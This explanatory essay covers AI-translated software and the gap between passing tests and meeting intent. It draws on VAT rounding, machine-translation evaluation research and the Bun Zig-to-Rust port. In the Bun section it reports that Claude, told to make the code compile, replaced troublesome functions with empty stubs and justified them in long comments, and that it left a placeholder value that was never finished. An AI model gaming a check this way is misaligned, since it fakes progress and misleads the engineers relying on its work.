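# The gap between code and intent in AI-translated software

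## What a program does and what it is for

Software migration, or porting, means moving an existing program to another programming language, framework or platform. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, lists the usual motives in a guide to the subject: a trade-off that the original developers accepted has started to cause problems, a better option has appeared, or the old language's ecosystem is shrinking. Until recently, a large migration took a team of engineers years. AI models now do much of the work, and each translated piece often looks right and passes its tests. The finished system can still break a requirement that isn't written in any single piece, or keep doing something nobody wants any more. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does.

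### Code, tests, specifications and intent

Source code is the text that programmers write in a language such as Python, JavaScript or Rust. They divide it into functions, named pieces that each take some inputs and return a result, and spread the functions over files. A large system can have thousands of files. It also uses databases and settings, and other companies' programs may send it data or read its output.

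To check that the code works, programmers keep a test suite, a fixed collection of inputs with expected results that a computer runs against the program automatically. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Lahiri points out that testing checks a program on finitely many inputs, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include. A mathematical proof can cover every input, but somebody first has to write down what to prove.

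That written statement is a specification, an account of what a program must do that is precise enough to check the program against. A test suite is a partial specification because it gives the right answers only for the inputs it lists. Intent is broader and vaguer. It is what the people who commission, run and use a system want from it, whether or not anyone has written it down. A computer can check a program against a specification, but according to Lahiri, only the user can judge whether the specification is right. If it is wrong, a program can meet it on every input and still not do what people want.

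Programmers have long trusted compilers to translate source code into machine instructions while preserving the program's meaning. A language model offers no such guarantee, so somebody has to check its translation afterward. Some people now describe AI models as the next step after compilers, but Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) rejects the comparison because of this difference.

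The models that do this work mostly run as coding agents, which plan the work, read and edit code, run the tests and try again, with little supervision. Lahiri contrasts them with the tools of 2021, which suggested a line or a small block of code for the developer to accept or reject. According to Anthropic's guide, migrations suit agents well because the old code serves as a specification, the test suite checks the new code, and each failed test becomes the next item of work. This assumes that the new program should do what the old one did, bugs included, which may not be what anyone wants.

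### Three things a translation can keep or lose

At the smallest scale, a program's behavior is the result each line produces from given inputs. A translator who knows both languages well can check this by reading a few lines.

The observable behaviour of a whole system is everything that users, or anything else outside it, can detect while it runs, such as its answers, error messages and timing. Two versions are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same observable behaviour on every input that matters. Carefully copying every line is neither necessary nor sufficient for a translation to achieve this.

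Intent also includes the reasons people built the system the way they did. A strange-looking step may exist because of a tax rule, a contract or an outage ten years ago. A translation can reproduce the step exactly but lose the reason for it. The loss does no harm until circumstances change and somebody has to decide whether to keep the step.

### An invoice with three totals

Suppose a British wholesaler sells a customer 1.25 metres each of black and red cable at £8.50 a metre. Each of the two invoice lines comes to £10.625. Value added tax (VAT), a sales tax, adds 20 per cent, which is £2.125 a line. The total has to be in whole pennies, so the program must round somewhere.

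| Method | VAT on each line | Total VAT |
|---|---|---|
| Round each line, ties to the even digit | £2.12 | £4.24 |
| Round each line, ties up | £2.13 | £4.26 |
| Add the lines, then round | £2.125 | £4.25 |

The amount £2.125 lies exactly halfway between £2.12 and £2.13. Rounding ties to the even digit gives £2.12, because 2 is even. This avoids the upward bias that builds up in the totals of long columns when ties are always rounded up, though it looks strange. In a Python developers' thread, *Change in Python 3's "round" behavior*, Serhiy Storchaka says it is what users want in most cases.

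What the line does depends on the language. Dickinson (2010), in *r82051*, a note for Python's documentation, recorded that Python 3 rounds exact ties to the even digit, whereas Python 2 rounded them away from zero. `round(2.125, 2)` therefore gives 2.13 in Python 2 and 2.12 in Python 3. A programmer who moves the invoice program from Python 2 to Python 3 without changing that line changes the total from £4.26 to £4.24. If a later port to JavaScript uses `toFixed`, the total goes back up to £4.26, because a 1999 draft of Ecma International's standard requires that function to round ties to the larger number.

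Suppose a program has one function that rounds and another that adds. Tests confirm that the rounding function turns 2.125 into 2.12, as its author intended, and that the adding function turns 2.12 and 2.12 into 4.24. Each function is correct on its own, but neither shows whether the program should round before it adds. O'Reilly's *AI code review only catches half of your bugs* describes a class of errors, like getting this order wrong, that no reviewer can find from the code alone because they would need to know what the code was supposed to do.

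For this invoice, the rules of the tax authority, HMRC, determine which total is right. Under HMRC's *VAT guide (VAT Notice 700)*, a business that invoices other businesses may calculate VAT line by line. It may round each line down to a tenth of a penny, which leaves £2.125 unchanged and gives a total of £4.25, or round each line to the nearest penny. Under *VATREC12030*, a page of HMRC's internal manual, half a penny rounds up, which gives £4.26. So two of the three totals can be right, depending on which method the wholesaler has chosen. HMRC also requires the wholesaler to be consistent, which nobody can verify from a single invoice. The third total, £4.24, could also be right, because the manual tells officials to allow another rounding method if a trader proposes one and the result is fair and reasonable. What the program should print could therefore depend on a letter in a filing cabinet.

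The reason behind the rule matters too. A third reel of cable at the same price brings the VAT to £6.375. HMRC lets the wholesaler drop the fraction and charge £6.37 in VAT. A shop that works out VAT on each sale may not routinely round down, but it can round to the nearest penny and charge £6.38. HMRC's *VATREC12010* explains that rounding between businesses is normally neutral, because it affects the tax the supplier owes and the tax the customer reclaims equally, but members of the public can't reclaim the tax. If the wholesaler opens a shop and runs the same program at the till, the line that drops fractions will be wrong there, even though the code hasn't changed and every test still passes. A programmer who knew the reason for the line would know to check it.

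Sometimes there is no rule outside the code to define the correct result. The pub chain J D Wetherspoon fought HMRC over rounding as far as the European Court of Justice. According to VATupdate, the British tribunal that referred the case observed that neither the EU directives nor UK legislation specified whether to round at the level of each item, each line, each transaction or the periodic tax return. Sharpston (2008), in *Opinion of Advocate General Sharpston*, cited an earlier ruling that left the matter to member states, within the principles of neutrality and proportionality. A programmer could not have determined the correct total from the legislation.

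### The weak claim and the strong claim

People often summarize such failures by saying that models are strong locally and weak globally. This can mean two things, which need very different evidence.

In its weak form, the claim is that correct parts do not guarantee a correct whole, and the invoice example is enough to prove it. Suppose the parts of a system satisfy specifications S₁ to Sₙ, and the people who commissioned it want W. Correct parts guarantee a correct whole only if S₁ to Sₙ, together with the way the parts connect, imply W. "Rounds ties to the even digit" and "returns the sum of its inputs" do not imply "charges VAT by the method this trader has adopted". This argument is not specific to AI, since a person who translated the invoice program one function at a time could make the same mistake. The weak form still needs evidence of how often migrations fail as systems when all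 their pieces pass, and how much damage follows.

The strong form of the claim is that models themselves are specifically worse at translating whole programs than at translating the parts. This is much harder to show than it looks, because a program with many parts has many chances to fail. If a program has 100 functions and a model gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model with no special weakness at whole programs would therefore be expected to translate 99 per cent of functions but only about 37 per cent of such programs correctly, and a benchmark showing that gap could be mistaken for evidence of a special weakness.

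A better test counts how often the whole is wrong when every part is right. Researchers have run this test on small tasks. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) studies the "compositionality gap", a measure from Press and colleagues. For two steps, f and g, the gap is the share of examples on which a model gets from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)) correctly, but fails when asked to go directly from x to g(f(x)). In one task, f takes a book to its author and g takes the author to a year of birth. Press and colleagues found the gap in the GPT-3 family in 2022, and the 2025 work found it in newer models on a wider set of tasks, including short sums and translation of single words.

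This is good evidence that the effect can exist, but weak evidence about software, because the models had to give one short answer immediately. A coding agent can work through the steps in order, run the assembled program and check its output. The equivalent experiment for code would measure how often assembled systems fail when all their parts pass their own tests.

The test would also have to control for what the model had been told. If a model prints £4.24 without having seen HMRC's notice, it lacked a fact, and the failure tells us little about its ability to put parts together. If it was given the notice and the wholesaler's chosen method, and still gets the parts right but the total wrong, that is some evidence for the strong form of the claim. Human engineers should do the same task with the same files. If they show the same gap, whole systems are hard for people too, and the claim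 should drop the word "specifically".

### Where things stand in late 2026

Agents finish large migrations. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an 11-day port of more than half a million lines. Agents also helped GitHub move the software that runs its Copilot assistant into Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) puts that job at 800,000 lines of production code and describes it as unaffordable before agents existed. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) adds that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 separately submitted sets of changes, with human review, while GitHub kept shipping releases. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists further rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, but being listed there doesn't prove that agents did the work.

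Microsoft advertised a job with the goal of one engineer translating a million lines of code in one month. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen called it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. His objection underestimated how fast agents can produce code. He also worried about the boards of banks and government departments, who would love to believe the promise. That worry holds up better, because producing code quickly doesn't show that the new system still does what the old one was for.

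It is still unclear what a completed migration loses and how anyone would detect the loss. Anthropic faced this problem when it moved its Messages API, the interface through which customers' programs reach Claude, from Python to Rust. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of a live system often rely on quirks that the test suite doesn't cover, which made the new code harder to verify than to generate. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but checking took months. Smith (2026), in *Anthropic’s Rust Rewrite Shows Where the Real Work in AI-Driven Migrations Lives*, draws the same lesson for other companies and tells them to invest in verification. The new version cut processor use by 70 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026).

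## What was learned from translating documents

Researchers in machine translation, the automatic translation of human languages, met this problem years before anyone gave a model half a million lines of code to port. Their systems had become good at translating single sentences, and the researchers usually scored translations one sentence at a time as well.

### A claim of parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft reported that their system's English translations of Chinese news stories were "at human parity" with those of professionals. The stories came from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), a yearly event where research groups compare systems on the same texts. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time. Parity meant there was no statistically significant difference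 between the human and machine scores.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, suspected that this way of scoring hid a difference. They showed professional translators Microsoft's output side by side with the professional translation of the same articles. The translators, who had nearly 14 years of experience on average, judged 55 whole articles and also single sentences in random order. Four of them saw the Chinese original and chose the version that conveyed its meaning better. Four others saw only the English and chose the version that read better. Both groups could also call a tie. To catch careless raters, the researchers scrambled the words in some items.

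| Question | Shown | Chose human | Chose machine | Machine's share, counting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Sentences | 86 | 103 | 50% |
| Which conveys the meaning better? | Articles | 104 | 74 | 37% |
| Which is better English? | Sentences | 106 | 66 | 32% |
| Which is better English? | Articles | 99 | 44 | 22% |

When the translators compared single sentences for meaning, they had no statistically significant preference and, if anything, leaned towards the machine version. When they compared whole articles, they significantly preferred the human version. One article was about a new app, which the human translator called "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw only one of those sentences could not have known that the name changed in the others.

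The study was small, and its raters often disagreed with each other. It also differed from Microsoft's by using professionals and side-by-side comparison. But those changes can't explain the result on meaning, since raters using the same method showed no significant preference when they compared single sentences. Context is the more likely explanation. Raters preferred the human version for fluency even in single sentences, so the parity had only ever held for meaning.

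Like other leading systems of the time, the model translated each sentence without seeing the rest of the document, so none of this showed that it was bad at using context. Similarly, a model might print the wrong VAT total because nobody has shown it HMRC's notice.

### What a single sentence leaves out

Translation into French gives simple examples of errors that a rater can't catch from one sentence:

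- A pronoun can point to the wrong thing. "The key is missing. It was on the table this morning." The French word for key, *clé*, is feminine, so "it" should be *elle*. *Il était sur la table ce matin* is faultless French, but it isn't about the key.
- A term can change halfway. A lease mentions a "deposit" in clause 2 and again in clause 9. *Dépôt de garantie* and *caution* are both common words for it, but a tenant who finds one in each clause may think there are two payments.
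- The translator may have to supply words that the original leaves out. "He has never seen the sea. I have." An English reader fills in "seen it", but French can't stop after "have". *J'en ai* ("I have some") is a reasonable translation of "I have" alone and makes no sense here.
- Politeness can shift. A doctor asks a patient, "Are you sleeping well? Do you take anything for it?" The first "you" becomes the formal *vous* and the second becomes *tu*, the word for friends and children.

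Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, measured how often sentence translations that seem good on their own are wrong when read together. They trained a model to translate English subtitles into Russian one sentence at a time and ran it on 2,000 pairs of consecutive sentences. Annotators first judged each sentence alone and found both translations good in 1,789 pairs. They then read the two sentences in each of those pairs together and rejected 140 pairs, or about 8 per cent. Their instructions allowed them to reject a pair only if no further context could make it acceptable, so the true rate may be higher.

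Software needs a similar count. Even at a rate of eight per cent, if each pair failed independently, about half of all ten-sentence passages made entirely of good sentences would contain at least one such error.

The biggest group of failures, 37 per cent, came mostly from politeness and the speaker's gender, which Russian marks on some verbs. Omitted words caused 29 per cent, and inconsistent translation of names or repeated phrases caused 14 per cent. Pronouns that refer back to something, which researchers had studied a lot, caused only 6 per cent.

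### Tests in which only the context decides

The standard scores barely reflected these errors. BLEU, the best known, measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference. If a name has two accepted forms in Russian, a system that uses one of them throughout is about as likely to miss the reference every time as to match it every time, so on average consistency doesn't raise its score.

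Voita and colleagues therefore built contrastive tests. Each one gives the model a few lines of dialogue and two or more translations that differ in a single respect, such as whether the last line uses the formal or the informal "you". Every option is a plausible translation of its line in isolation, and the right one depends on the other lines. The model assigns each option a probability rather than writing its own translation, and it passes if the right option gets the highest. Half of the politeness tests call for the formal word and half for the informal one, so a model that ignores the context scores exactly 50 per cent.

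They used the tests to compare their sentence-by-sentence model with a version that revised each translation using the preceding lines. The second version scored higher on politeness (81.6 per cent, up from 50.0), omitted verbs (80.0, up from 28.4) and names (58.1, up from 45.9). The BLEU scores were almost identical, at 32.40 and 32.38, so a team that looked only at BLEU would have concluded that context made no difference.

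Contrastive tests also have limits. According to *Improving Long Context Document-Level Machine Translation* (2023), they are tied to particular languages and score prepared answers, which may differ from what the system would write itself. A model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, suggested replacing the context with random text to see whether the translation gets worse. If it doesn't, the model wasn't using the context. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) applied this test to nine large language models. The models translated documents better than older systems did, but were no better at translating pronouns.

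### Models that can read the whole document

Current models can take in a whole document at once, which largely removes the handicap of 2018. For its 2025 contest, WMT supplied whole documents, and for most languages professional translators marked errors and scored each passage, usually a paragraph, out of 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group for 14 of 16 language pairs and equalled or beat the human translation in 10. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15. The organisers caution that the human translations may not have had the editing that a published book or a sworn translation gets, and that the annotators' taste may have influenced the scores.

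*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores that appear to show parity on documents measure documents at all. Using WMT's 2025 English-to-Korean material, the team assembled mixed documents whose passages came from different systems, so that terms, names and formality could change partway through. Ten professional translators scored passages in isolation, in normal documents and in mixed ones, making 18,420 judgements in all. Normal documents averaged 86.11 and mixed ones 86.93. The translators marked about the same number of errors in both, and all 14 automatic metrics tested scored the two kinds alike.

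Readers could tell normal documents from mixed ones when asked to. Three raters compared matching passages from each and, in 87.3 per cent of trials, picked the normal one as the work of a single translator. Kim and colleagues blame the scoring method for missing this difference, because it gives annotators the whole document to read but nowhere to record a judgement of it. Läubli and colleagues had asked for one verdict on each whole article, which may be why their raters did register a difference.

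The experiment covers one language pair and one scoring method. Mixing systems disrupts consistency but does not create other errors, such as a mistranslated pronoun within one system's output. The experiment still weakens the 2025 contest as evidence, because WMT used the same scoring method for most of its language pairs. The contest is good evidence that the best models translate passages about as well as the professionals hired for it, but poor evidence of whether those passages are coherent as a whole.

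Another way to judge a translation is to test what readers understand from it. For *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), four models translated 360 short English texts, each about one person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian, and native speakers counted the people in each translation. If an architect is "she" in one sentence and "he" in the next, a reader counts two. EuroLLM 22B had the best automatic quality score, or tied for it, in all three languages, yet readers got the right number for only 77 to 81 per cent of its translations. For Gemma 3 12B, which scored no better on quality, they got 87 to 89 per cent right. These are small open models, far behind the best of 2026, so the percentages don't apply to the leading models. The mistake can be serious. The paper cites news reports of officials rejecting asylum applications because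 "I" had become "we", as if more than one person were applying.

Much stronger models still make related errors. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,456 inputs that most leading systems get wrong. One input is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both translated "nurses" into Czech as the feminine *sestry*, although holders of a men's record are men. The sentence itself contains all the information the models needed, so missing context can't explain the error. Contributors chose the inputs because models fail on them, so the collection can't show how common such errors are.

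Each input comes with a written rule. In this case, the rule is that the translation must not use the feminine word. A model that could not have produced the right translation can still check whether a translation follows the rule, much as a programmer can use a test suite to check code that someone else wrote.

Specialist vocabulary also remains difficult. In a call for entries to a 2026 contest, WMT said that translation was nearly at human level for general text in languages with plenty of data, but far from solved for scientific, technical and legal texts. The findings paper on terminology, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is subtitled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", which suggests the systems more often lacked the right term than failed to apply one they had.

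### How far the comparison with code goes

The lesson about scoring probably applies to software too. A reviewer who can open every file in a program but must approve them one at a time is in much the same position as the Korean translators. Paired tests of parts and whole systems would have to include direct questions about the whole system.

Software has two checks that prose lacks. The first is compilation. In a language such as Rust, a program won't compile if one file defines a function called `deposit` and another file calls it `caution`, but nothing stops a translator from using both words for the same thing in a lease. Compilation doesn't check whether the invoice program should round before it adds, though. The second check is to run the program and look at the result. The closest equivalent for a translation is something like the people-counting experiment, which needed human readers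 because language models gave inconsistent counts.

Code also leaves much less room for variation than prose. Zouhar and colleagues point out that a text has many acceptable translations. A programmer can write the same program in many ways too, but its results must stay the same. If an invoice should be for £4.25, a program that produces one for £4.24 is wrong. Readers can also work around inconsistencies in a text. Someone who sees "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in one article will probably guess that they are the same app, but a program that looks up a customer under a slightly different name finds nobody, or creates a second customer. A small inconsistency can therefore do more harm in code than in prose, though it is often easier to catch if somebody runs the part of the program where it occurs.

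The comparison is weakest when the answer lies outside the text. Voita and colleagues made sure that the lines in each test contained enough information to determine the right translation. Real dialogue often doesn't, but a human translator can watch the film to find out whether two characters are on formal terms. For the invoice program, the only such source is the letter in the wholesaler's filing cabinet. The document tests measure how well a model uses context, and using context better would not help a model that had never seen the letter.

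## Lines that look the same and behave differently

Suppose a program numbers the days of the week from 0 for Sunday to 6 for Saturday, and finds the previous day with `(day - 1) % 7`, where `%` gives the remainder after a division. The line is legal in both Python and Java. On a Sunday, Python gives 6, which is Saturday, but Java gives -1, which isn't a day. If a translator copies the line from Python into Java, it will give the wrong result only on Sundays.

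This mistake has nothing to do with the rest of the system. If models are strong locally, they should rarely make it.

### How well models translate small pieces

In 2023, Pan and colleagues found that the worst model translated 2.1 per cent of programs correctly and the best 47.3 per cent. In *Algorithm-Based Pipeline for Reliable and Intent-Preserving Code Translation with LLMs*, Dipto, Mondal and Roy (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on Pan's Java and Python programs. They counted a translation as correct only if it compiled, ran and passed every test, and 67.7 per cent of translations met that standard.

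Dipto and colleagues write in their introduction that models often keep an algorithm's overall structure but lose low-level details. They draw this claim from earlier work, but their own error counts fit it fairly well. Of the failures that occurred while a program was running, 55 per cent came from reading input or converting values between types. One Java program read two numbers, then two lists, and scanned the lists from the end. The Python translation kept the scan but was written as if all the input would be on one line, so its lists were too short and it crashed when it tried to access items that weren't there.

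The researchers then had the models describe the algorithm in words, including what to read and in what order, before writing the code from that description. Accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent. The original program already contained everything in the description, so at least some of the first failures involved details the models had been given, which suggests that local work isn't always easy.

Scores are much higher on single functions. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on two collections of them, and it got 92.9 and 89.8 per cent right. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, scored 93.2 and 90.1 per cent on the same functions, so much of the difference from Pan's results must come from the tasks rather than from three years of progress.

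Accuracy also depends on the direction of translation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 99 per cent of functions right from C++ to Python and 76 per cent from Python to C++. *CodePivot* (2026) reports a far wider gap for the older DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored at least 92 per cent into Python from each of nine languages but between 8 and 57 per cent into C++ from eight. In *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), a smaller model, Codestral, scored about 77 per cent into Java and 42 per cent into Go. Fan and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to types. A C++ programmer has to state what kind of value each variable holds, but a Python programmer usually doesn't, so a model translating from Python to C++ must work out types that aren't given in the line it is translating.

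Sometimes a model can't tell from the source code which type a translated function should return. In one example, a model translated a JavaScript function into C# that returned an array of whole numbers, while the tests expected a list. Both are reasonable C#, but the tests couldn't use the array. When models translated whole classes (bundles of related functions and data), more than half of the sampled failures were mismatches like this between what a function accepts or returns and what its callers expect. DeepSeek-V4-Flash translated only 22.9 per cent of classes correctly. If the model wasn't told which interface the tests would use, part of that low score reflects wrong guesses about the interface.

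Tests can also make a model look better than it is. *TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 with extended thinking passed 95.5 per cent of function translations between C++, Java and Python, but this excludes the tasks that no model solved. The study also added tests with heavy workloads to measure speed, and discarded any input on which the correct C++, Java and Python versions disagreed. They can disagree, for example, because C++ integers have a fixed size and can overflow, whereas Python integers grow as needed. Discarding such inputs is sensible in a study of speed, but it removes the cases that would expose a line that looks the same and behaves differently.

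The heavy workloads also exposed a slowdown in a translation by CodeLlama, an older model. The model had moved one operation out of a loop while translating a C++ routine that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. On small numbers, its version gave the right answers in 0.02 seconds, as fast as a good translation. On large numbers, it took 11.2 seconds, while the good translation still took 0.02.

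The models in these studies are well behind the ones engineers now use for large ports, and most got a single attempt with no chance to run the code. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to what an agent produces after compiling, testing and correcting its work, and Bun is a better guide.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, bundles code for websites and runs tests. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after releasing it, releasing it twice or never releasing it. Rust's compiler rejects the first two mistakes in ordinary code, and Rust releases most memory automatically.

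Software engineers have long advised each other never to rewrite a large working program. Joel Spolsky made the case in 2000, but Willison (2026) argues that coding agents have changed the trade-off. Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, during which they could have fixed and added nothing else. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 instead. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result, but his account is unusually detailed, including about what went wrong.

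The Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner chose to port all of it at once and keep the new code as close as possible to the old, leaving improvements for later. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a rulebook. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, puts the rulebook at 600 lines and quotes some of its rules. One banned Rust's standard tools for files and networks, because Bun has its own. Another let the agent reorder steps where Rust's compiler would reject the order in the Zig code, but required a note so that nobody comparing the two versions later would be confused.

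The second document was a table of lifetimes, which Sumner had Claude write before any code was translated. A lifetime is the part of a program's run during which a piece of memory is safe to use. Rust's compiler needs this information. Zig code depends on it too, but it may exist only in a comment or in the programmer's head. Agents went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it and proposed a lifetime. Two more agents looked for flaws in each proposal before it went into the table.

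A trial on three files followed. According to Anthropic, one agent translated them by the rulebook, another translated them as a senior Rust engineer would, and a third wrote new rules based on the differences. The trial revealed two serious problems that would otherwise have spread through all 1,448 files.

For the full run, Sumner had about 64 copies of Claude working at once. One wrote each file, two reviewed it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions, saw the changes without the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection, and Rust released the connection's memory a few lines later, as it normally should. But the library closes connections a moment after the request, so it would have used memory that no longer belonged to it and then released that memory a second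 time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the bug, which required knowing something about the library's behavior that the code didn't show.

None of the code worked at first. Sumner had split the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, and the compiler reported some 16,000 errors. Told to make everything compile, Claude began replacing troublesome functions with empty ones and adding long comments to excuse the workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

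The last step was to run the tests, which are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, so the same tests could run against both the Zig and the Rust versions. In the first full run on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed. Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026, on its eleventh day, after the whole suite had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. On Linux, the suite ran 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests. At list prices, the model's work cost about $165,000.

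### What the tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port, all already fixed. He writes that most came from code that reads the same in both languages but means something different in each, and he explains four of them.

The first involved an assertion, a line that checks something the programmer believes must be true. Simplified, the two versions were:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);           // Zig
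debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);   // Rust
```

Each line adds a file to a record that Bun's development server keeps, then checks that the file is in the right place. The server uses the record to refresh a web page when its programmer saves a change. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program has to add the file before it can check the result. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, a piece of code that the compiler expands or removes, and the compiler removes the whole line from the release builds that users download. Removing the check was intended, but it also stopped the server from adding the file, which broke page refreshing for some projects that use React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. Debug builds, which developers use while working on Bun, kept the line and worked correctly.

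The second bug came from reading text as 16-bit units, which are two bytes each. A seven-byte file makes three units with one byte left over. Bun's Zig code called a helper function that divided the length by two and ignored any remainder. Claude replaced it with a function from a Rust library that does the same conversion but stops the program if a byte is left over. A damaged text file that used to produce a string now crashed Bun. The helper accepted odd lengths because its division rounded down, but this wasn't visible in the line that called it.

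The third was an unfinished job. Bun keeps a list of long file names and adds overflow blocks when the list fills up. The Zig code calculated the size of each block from the size of the list, giving 2,048 names. Claude wrote 64, with a comment saying that this was a stand-in until a later phase supplied the proper value. The later phase never did. The published limits fit a list of 8,192 names with 4,095 overflow blocks:

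| Names per block | Calculation | Most names Bun could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 | about 8.4 million |
| 64 | 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 | 270,272 |

Real projects reached the lower limit and triggered an old bug that Claude had copied from the Zig code, in which the program tried to use one block more than existed. Hardly anyone could have noticed the bug while the limit was 8.4 million. The Zig builds for macOS and Linux left out the check for this, so they would have overwritten whatever came next in memory. The Rust version kept the check and stopped the program.

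The fourth bug added a stray letter, so users saw the package "oxfmt" displayed as "oxfmtr". Bun's programmers put markers such as `<r>` in messages to control colours on the screen. In Zig, the compiler converts the markers before the program runs, so none remain when Bun inserts a package name into a message. The Rust function searched for markers in the finished message, including the name. One command prints package names as clickable links, and the code that ends a link finishes with a backslash. That backslash landed just before the closing `<r>`, and the function treated the two as one sequence, which left the "r" on the screen. The Rust code converted the markers too late, but the error appeared only when the inserted text contained a link.

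Someone who reads Zig and Rust well could have caught the first mistake from the line itself, as with the day of the week. Catching the second required reading the helper, the third required knowing how big the list was, and the fourth required knowing what other code would pass in. All four mistakes are in a few lines of code, but three can't be caught by reading only those lines, so they don't divide neatly into local and global ones.

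### Can a suite that missed old bugs check a port?

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, thinks the tests were never good enough to rely on. As Kelley (2026) describes it in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, the case for shipping a million new lines is that the test suite will catch any bugs in them. But the same suite had missed the long list of bugs in the Zig code that were Sumner's reason for the port. Kelley asks why it should do better with a million lines of "unreviewed slop".

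"Unreviewed" can only mean unreviewed by people, because two AI reviewers checked every line. Sumner also says he read a lot of the code himself, side by side with the Zig. He gave the reviews as one reason to trust the port, so his case never depended on the test suite alone, but the objection to the suite still needs an answer.

A port has to meet a different standard from a new program, because it should behave like the original. If the old and new versions both pass the same suite, they agree on everything it checks. If Claude copies a bug from the Zig version that no test covers, users are no worse off than before. During the port, the suite is there to expose differences between the two versions, and it can do that well even if it is poor at finding mistakes they share. Bun's suite was evidently good at exposing differences, since 972 test files failed on the first full run.

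This answers the objection as Kelley puts it, but a weaker version still holds. One of the old bugs caused a crash when a program reset a compression stream while still writing to it. If no test did that, the suite could neither find the crash nor compare the two versions in that situation. Bun 1.4.0 fixed 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig release, which suggests the tests missed a fair number of such situations. Anthropic advises teams to run their tests against deliberately broken code before a migration, which would reveal some of these gaps.

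Rust's compiler catches some of the bugs that the tests miss. Many of the old bugs were memory errors, and the compiler rules out the most common kinds in most of the new code. The exception is code inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers can do things that the compiler doesn't check. Sumner says these blocks make up about 4 per cent of the code, though his figures (27,000 lines out of 780,000) come to 3.5 per cent. Most of the blocks are a single line that either calls a C library or uses a pointer (a memory address) from C++.

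Piirainen argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that the number of `unsafe` blocks suggests the port failed to deliver the memory safety that justified it. Piirainen wrote as a disappointed user before the stable release and gave no measurements. A mistake in an `unsafe` block can corrupt memory that safe code uses, so the 3.5 per cent of lines in these blocks can cause a larger share of the problems. But the Zig version had no equivalent marking, and its programmers had to check everything by hand.

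The available measurements favour the port. Prisma, a database company that runs Bun in production, ran the same script on both versions. Memory use in the Zig version passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds and kept growing until the system killed the process. The Rust version peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. A database connection pool that used to lock up after a restart also recovered under the Rust version. These are two faults at one company, but they are the kind that Sumner ported Bun to eliminate.

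The compiler cannot catch the four regressions because each of those lines is valid Rust. These regressions are the best evidence for Kelley's position. In all four, the new version behaved differently from the old one, which the suite should have caught if it was testing for sameness, but the tests passed. The regressions also got past two reviewers who had been told to assume the code was wrong. Anyone who merged a port only because its tests passed would have shipped them.

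The total of 19 regressions in 535,496 lines, or about one per 28,000, supports Sumner. That rate is far lower than the function benchmarks would suggest, and compiling, reviewing and testing probably account for much of the difference. The 128 fixed bugs also far outweigh the regressions, if the 19 are nearly all there were.

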